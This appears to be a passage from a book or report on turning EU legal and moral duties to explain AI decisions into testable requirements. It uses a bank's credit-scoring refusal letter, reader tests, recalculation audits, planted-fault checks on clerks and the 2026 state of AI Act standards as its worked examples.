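People can also be at fault without having caused the harm, and an inspector who looks only for causes would leave such faults out. Uber's rules required drug tests before employment and after a crash, but the company never tested this operator. The NTSB treated the missed tests as evidence of a poor safety culture, although it found that drugs had not affected her driving.

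## Turning legal and moral standards into testable requirements

Uber's own rules specified when it had to test operators for drugs, so investigators could easily establish that it had missed the tests. The duty to explain a credit score is much less definite. Under the judgment on CK's phone contract, the decorator's bank must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. An engineer can't build such an explanation, and an inspector can't check it, until someone has decided what she should be able to understand and how to test whether she does.

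Gyevnar and colleagues consider it a mistake to read legal transparency requirements as instructions to engineers, because design decisions alone cannot meet them. They suggest asking instead which design decisions help or hinder the law's purpose. They also cite a warning from Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that organisations may get away with poor automated decisions as long as people receive "some" explanation, even if they can't use it to challenge the result. A testable requirement can guard against this if the test covers what people can do with the explanation.

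### From an interest to a method

Markus Langer, Daniel Oster and colleagues, among them Hermanns, linked people's interests to technical methods in *What Do We Want from Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (2021). Their model is a chain with four parts. For the decorator's refusal letter, they might be:

1. Interest: she wants to correct any mistake, and to contest the refusal if it was unjustified.
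2. Understanding: she has to know which facts the bank used, which of them counted against her and what would have changed the result.
3. Information: she needs a list of those facts with their values, the main reasons and a counterfactual.
4. Method: the bank takes the list from its records, the reasons from a readable model or an attribution method with a fixed reference applicant, and the counterfactual from a search.

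The chain can break at any link, and each link needs its own test:

| Link | How it can break | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Method to information | The letter blames her uneven income when the score depended on her postcode | Change each fact in the recorded case and run the model again |
| Information to understanding | She takes "short trading history" to mean that she hasn't been with the bank for long | Ask people like her what the letter means |
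| Understanding to interest | She notices a wrong income figure, but nobody reads her objection | Send in objections to planted errors and count how many the bank corrects |

Langer, Oster and colleagues distinguish between being able to tell whether an interest is satisfied and actually having it satisfied. If the letter shows the decorator that her income was recorded with a zero missing, she can tell that the bank has treated her wrongly, but she still has no loan.

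The bank can also start from the wrong interest. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Quality Properties to Practice* that asking people which explanations they want is unreliable. People are answering about an imagined situation, and they tend to say yes to any explanation because they don't think of its drawbacks. The bank might learn more from what refused applicants ask at the counter.

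### A requirement for run time

For the letter, the bank could write these requirements:

- When the system recommends a refusal, the bank sends the applicant a letter at least 14 days before it closes the file.
- The letter lists every fact about the applicant that the model received, with its value.
- The letter names one change within the applicant's power. With only that change, the same version of the model gives a risk of 6 per cent or less.
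- After reading a letter for ten minutes, at least 80 per cent of test readers can name the two facts that counted most against the applicant.
- After the same ten minutes, at least 80 per cent can pick the change that would have altered the result from a list of four.

The 14 days, the ten minutes and both 80 per cent figures are invented.

The second and third requirements don't need a percentage pass mark, because software can check every letter before it goes out, with one comparison and one run of the model. A pass mark of 95 per cent would only permit avoidable errors. If no change within her power would be enough, the letter should say so.

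Testing the last two requirements takes human readers, who should resemble the bank's applicants. The correct answers should come from the model's calculation, because if they came from the letter, a letter with false reasons could get full marks. If 160 of 200 readers (80 per cent) succeed, the real share among all applicants could be anywhere from about 74 to 85 per cent. The bank would need about 170 successes to be reasonably sure that the share is at least 80 per cent. Readers who don't know the right change will also guess it from a list of four a quarter of the time, so a result of 80 per cent means that only about 73 per cent knew it. The bank could measure how much people can guess without any explanation by giving a second group a bare refusal.

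An average can also hide a group in which nobody understands the letter. If one applicant in ten reads the language poorly and none of them understands the letter, the bank still reaches 80 per cent as long as 89 per cent of the other applicants understand it. The requirement should therefore set a minimum for each group that the bank can identify in advance.

### A requirement for inspection

For the auditor, the bank could add a requirement about its records, again with invented figures:

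- An inspector draws 300 decisions at random from the past two years. For at least 99 per cent of them, an engineer who did not build the system can recalculate the risk to within 0.1 percentage points, using only the stored input, settings and model version.

If all 300 recalculations succeed, the inspector can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the bank's decisions would fail. If 297 succeed, the bank passes, but the real failure rate could be as high as 2.6 per cent. The failures may also share a cause: three from the same week suggest that the bank lost a version of the model, which would affect everyone who applied that week.

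The inspector should draw the sample from the bank's letters and accounts, because a sample from the log can't include decisions that the log left out. The engineer also has to recalculate each risk, since software that looked up the stored score would pass every time. A similar requirement could cover the text on the clerk's panel. The requirement would have to be weaker for a language model whose answers vary.

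A successful recalculation doesn't show that the decision was right, because it repeats any mistake in the stored input.

### Who may set the thresholds

The GDPR and the AI Act contain no such figures. The bank can write its own figures into the purchase contract, but these bind only the software company. Data protection authorities can publish guidance on the GDPR's duty to explain, and they can enforce that duty, but the courts ultimately decide what it requires. For the AI Act, standards bodies can propose thresholds at the European Commission's request, and under certain conditions the Commission can set "common specifications" itself.

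Even an official pass mark would not settle the decorator's case, because the right to an explanation belongs to each person. If 80 per cent of test readers understood their letters, that is evidence that the bank's procedure generally works, but it doesn't help the bank much if the decorator can't understand hers. The bank would still owe her a better explanation when she asks for one.

A moral standard can be made testable in the same way. According to the argument from responsibility, the clerk has to be in a position to know what he is doing when he refuses someone. The bank could show its clerks 50 past recommendations, some based on a misread income or another bad reason, and require them to use the panel to pick out the flawed ones. But no authority can decide how many they must find before it is fair to hold them responsible. The bank would have to choose a figure and defend it to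 the people affected.

### Writing it down

A requirement can be measurable and still be so badly written that two engineers build different things. Obaidi and colleagues drew up a guideline for explainability requirements with ten properties:

| Property | What the writer should do |
|---|---|
| Unambiguity | Use precise terms that allow only one reading |
| Clarity | Write short, active sentences |
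| Understandability | Use plain language and the same word for the same thing |
| Verifiability | Give a time, a count or a percentage |
| Readability | Keep the wording simple |
| Structuredness | Follow a template |
| Singularity | Put one thing in each requirement |
| Objectivity | Leave out judgements such as "good" |
| Terminological clarity | Define terms and spell out abbreviations |
| Completeness | State who acts, what triggers it, what the system does and what should result |

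The AI Act's requirement for "clear and meaningful explanations" would fail several of these. That is acceptable in a law, which has to cover credit, hiring and much else, but it would be a flaw in the bank's order to its supplier.

Obaidi and colleagues looked for the properties by screening 70 papers, relying on eight of them, and interviewing three developers. Twenty practitioners then rated 21 candidate properties and picked the most and least important. Some of the ten properties overlap; for example, a requirement that is clear and understandable is almost certainly readable too.

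Practitioners ranked correctness among their top choices, but the guideline omits it because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement meets the real need. It omits fit with the audience for a similar reason. The chain from interest to method is meant to address both. A requirement to give every applicant the model's 20 largest weights within two seconds could satisfy all ten properties and still be useless to the decorator.

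The researchers also built the guideline into a tool that uses a language model to draft and check requirements. Six practitioners wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5 per cent, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds, though practice may explain some of the drop, since everyone used the tool second. Eighteen developers compared the results and found no significant difference in quality. The practitioners had the guideline in both rounds, so the experiment can't show whether the guideline itself improves requirements.

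One of the tool's weakest results was a requirement for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It reworded a complaint without identifying what the user needed, and it didn't specify which parts were hard to understand, when the explanations should appear or how to check them.

### From the AI Act to methods and questions

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the law. It groups the duties for high-risk systems under 11 requirements, divides these into smaller ones and assigns verification methods to each. It calls a method a control if it checks for a process, document or safeguard, and a test if it measures how the system behaves. It also classifies methods by whether they apply to the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

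Only 13 of the 66 methods in their tables are tests, and five of those concern robustness. All seven methods for human oversight and all four for record-keeping are controls. An inspector would confirm, for example, that a person can take over from the system at any time, or that the provider keeps track of its versions. These checks would not reveal that the person never overrides the system, or that a stored version no longer runs.

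Both methods for explainability are tests, but they don't test much. In one, the inspector verifies that the system uses a recognised technique, such as feature attribution, to explain its outputs understandably. Recognised techniques can give conflicting explanations of the same score, so using one doesn't ensure that an explanation is faithful. The inspector would also have to ask some applicants to find out whether they understand it. Buscemi and colleagues don't claim their mapping is complete. A reader test and a recalculation from records would be useful additions to it.

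They tried the mapping on a system at the Swedish vehicle maker Scania that looks for cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network and shows engineers why it flagged something. Explanations are probably easier to test there than at the bank, because the readers are specialists who can compare them with the network traffic.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) turns Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act and its annex on technical documentation into 94 checklist items and 488 questions for providers to answer. The questions cover one kind of hiring system, which uses another company's language model to read CVs, score candidates and draw up a shortlist. The researchers worked with developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. At half an hour per question, one person would need about six weeks to answer them all.

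One question is which features of a candidate the developers assume will predict job performance. As evidence, the developers could remove one item at a time from a CV and report how the score changes, which would test the first link in the chain. Another question is what tools, such as counterfactuals, help recruiters interpret a score. A provider can't answer such questions by ticking a box, but it is also hard to fail them, because they have no pass marks. Punzi and colleagues have not yet studied how well the toolkit works for the people who use it.

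The provider of the hiring system may not have the answers either. The AI Act requires the language model's maker to give authorities detailed documentation, including the reasons for its main design choices, but companies that build on the model receive only part of this. The Act relies on written agreements to fill the gap and encourages the EU's AI Office to recommend template terms for them. The Office had not published any when Punzi and colleagues wrote. A provider can still run the CV test on a closed model, because the test only requires querying it.

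### Checklists and experiments

Langer, Lazar and Baum use the duty of human oversight in Article 14 to discuss the choice between checking that safeguards exist and measuring whether they work. A checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseers about their tendency to trust the system too much, whether they have had enough training and whether there is a stop button. Auditors could complete such a list quickly and would probably agree on the results. But the list doesn't measure whether the overseers catch any faults, and someone could always add another item, such as the overseers' skills or the length of their shifts.

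In an experiment, overseers would supervise the system for a set time while researchers recorded which faulty outputs they noticed and whether they overrode them correctly. This measures what the law is meant to achieve, but specialists would have to run it, and the bank might have to repeat it whenever the software or the staff changed. Reliable conclusions often take several studies, and the results may not apply elsewhere, because supervising a vehicle takes hours of vigilance while a loan clerk may need training in moral reasoning.

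Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and experiments, for instance by adding an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. A bank with trained clerks, a written warning and a working button would clearly pass, so the rule would not call for an experiment.

It would be better to use the checklist only to reject systems. If the override button only attaches a comment to the file, the oversight is ineffective, and no experiment is needed to show it. But even when a system meets every item on the list, someone still has to measure whether the clerks catch faults before approving it.

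That measurement can be fairly cheap. The bank could mix invented applications with known faults into the clerks' ordinary work, much as airports insert images of weapons into the X-rays their screeners check. The result would apply to the bank's own clerks and workload, so the bank would not have to rely on findings from other settings. It would also have to count false alarms.

Such a test gives only a rough estimate of one clerk's detection rate. Someone who catches 14 of 20 planted faults may have a real rate anywhere between about 48 and 85 per cent, so the bank should pool many clerks' results and use them to judge its arrangements. The bank can also plant only the kinds of fault it already knows about. Testing which panel helps clerks most costs more and is better left to the software company, which could run a single experiment with clerks from several banks.

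Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best option available. A bank can avoid suspicion of justifying its choice afterwards by writing down the pass mark for a test before it sees the results. But small companies may not have anyone who can design such a test, and uncertainty about what the law requires could keep them from using AI at all.

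### Technical standards in December 2026

Harmonised standards could remove some of that uncertainty. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them as translating legal requirements into technical specifications. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the AI Act takes this method from product safety law, where authorities presume that a company complies with the law if it follows such a standard. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers.

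So far the AI Act has one harmonised standard. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that the reference to EN 18286, on quality management, had been published in the EU's Official Journal. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the presumption of conformity applies to Article 17, which requires providers to have a quality management system. A provider could therefore fully comply with the standard and still sell a scoring system with a panel that clerks don't understand.

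Two standards on logging are further from publication. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May. Its international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached the final draft stage by June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) gives June 2027 as the planned date for the European version.

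The standard on transparency and human oversight, which matters most for explanations, is the furthest behind. An early plan, still in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute ISS, covered logging, transparency and human oversight in a single document. Transparency and human oversight have since moved to a separate part, which ISS (2026) entered as a new project in March. That part was not among the drafts open for consultation in July, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). Danish Standards expected drafts on bias and data quality to go out for comment in September.

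Outside Europe's programme, ISO and IEC published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in 2025. They have also been working on guidance for human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, which was a committee draft when Langer, Lazar and Baum wrote. The engineering association IEEE has had a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, since 2021. It defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users and accident investigators. For users, level 3 requires a function that explains the system's latest action on request, and level 4 requires one that tells them what the system would do in a given situation.

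| Standard | What an inspector can measure with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Whether the provider has the required procedures and follows them | Whether the explanations are any good |
| prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970, logging | Once final, whether the system logs the required events | Whether anyone can recalculate a decision from the log |
| prEN 18229-3, transparency and oversight | Nothing yet | Everything about applicants' and clerks' understanding |
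| ISO/IEC TS 6254, explainability | Nothing directly, since it matches methods to people's aims | How well a method has to work |
| ISO/IEC 42105, human oversight | Probably little, since it is guidance | How many faults an overseer must catch |
| IEEE 7001, transparency | Which level the system reaches for each group | Whether people understand what they are shown |

So far, none of these contains a figure like the 80 per cent of test readers. IEEE 7001 comes closest to a measurable requirement for explanations, but an inspector can check that the required functions are present without asking users whether they help. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis that found the AI Act's rules too abstract to yield specific metrics for explainability, so the standards bodies would have to supply them.

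Providers can't wait for them to do so. According to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems do not depend on whether standards have been published. If no standard on transparency and oversight exists by 2 December 2027, the software company will have to find its own way to show that clerks can interpret its scores.

In October 2025 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the delayed drafts. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that they will skip the final formal vote on a draft if the public consultation goes well, and deal with the comments in the next version. One drawback is that a consumer group that finds the list of logged events too short could see the standard published unchanged. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and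 temporary.

Who sits on the standards committees also matters, because setting a pass mark for understanding partly means deciding how many people may be left confused. Questions to the Commission about the standards bodies' transparency rules and the mix of experts on the AI committee were followed by a complaint to the European Ombudsman. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission has proposed free access to standards written under EU law, a bigger role for civil society and clearer rules on common specifications (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*).

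### Fairness without an agreed definition

Some duties are hard to measure, even for a good committee with plenty of time. Langer, Lazar and Baum give fairness as an example, because it has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once.

Suppose 100 people apply for loans from each of two districts, and 90 in the first and 70 in the second would repay. A model that predicts repayment perfectly approves these 160 people. This is fair in that everyone who would repay gets a loan, but the approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. The bank could approve 80 people in each district only by refusing ten in the first who would repay and lending to ten in the second who would default. Improving the model's predictions therefore cannot remove the conflict between approving everyone who would repay and approving both districts at the same rate.

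A standard could require the bank to calculate and publish both figures. It could not determine which figure should stay within a limit, because that depends on what people think the bank owes to a poorer district. Fairness monitors raise the same problem. Langer, Lazar and Baum ask whether a monitor has succeeded if it detects only one kind of violation. An inspector can test whether it detects that kind reliably, but someone else has to decide whether that is enough.

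Psychological requirements are difficult to test in another way. Article 14 calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but planted faults can only show whether the clerk still checks the scores. Testing behaviour in place of a mental state seems sensible where possible, as long as nobody forgets that it is a substitute.

### When the measure becomes the target

Once an organisation has to meet a numerical target, it may find ways to do so that defeat the target's purpose. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975. The diesel cars that had low emissions only during the official test are an extreme case, but this can also happen without fraud.

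The bank's letter writers would soon notice that test readers remember "missed payments" better than "ratio of short-term liabilities to seasonal income". If their bonus depends on the reader test, they will be tempted to lead with missed payments whenever these played any part in the decision. Comprehension would rise while the letters became less faithful. The test's correct answers therefore have to come from the model's calculation, and the bank should always report comprehension and faithfulness together. Clerks tested with planted faults may similarly learn to recognise the invented applications, for example because these never include a handwritten note.

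An inspector can make this harder by changing the questions from year to year, choosing the sample without notice and writing some of the planted cases. Comparing the test results with evidence the bank does not produce for the test, such as what happened to real applicants who objected, also helps. If more test readers understand the letters every year but the letters do not lead to more real mistakes being found, the bank has probably only become better at passing the test.
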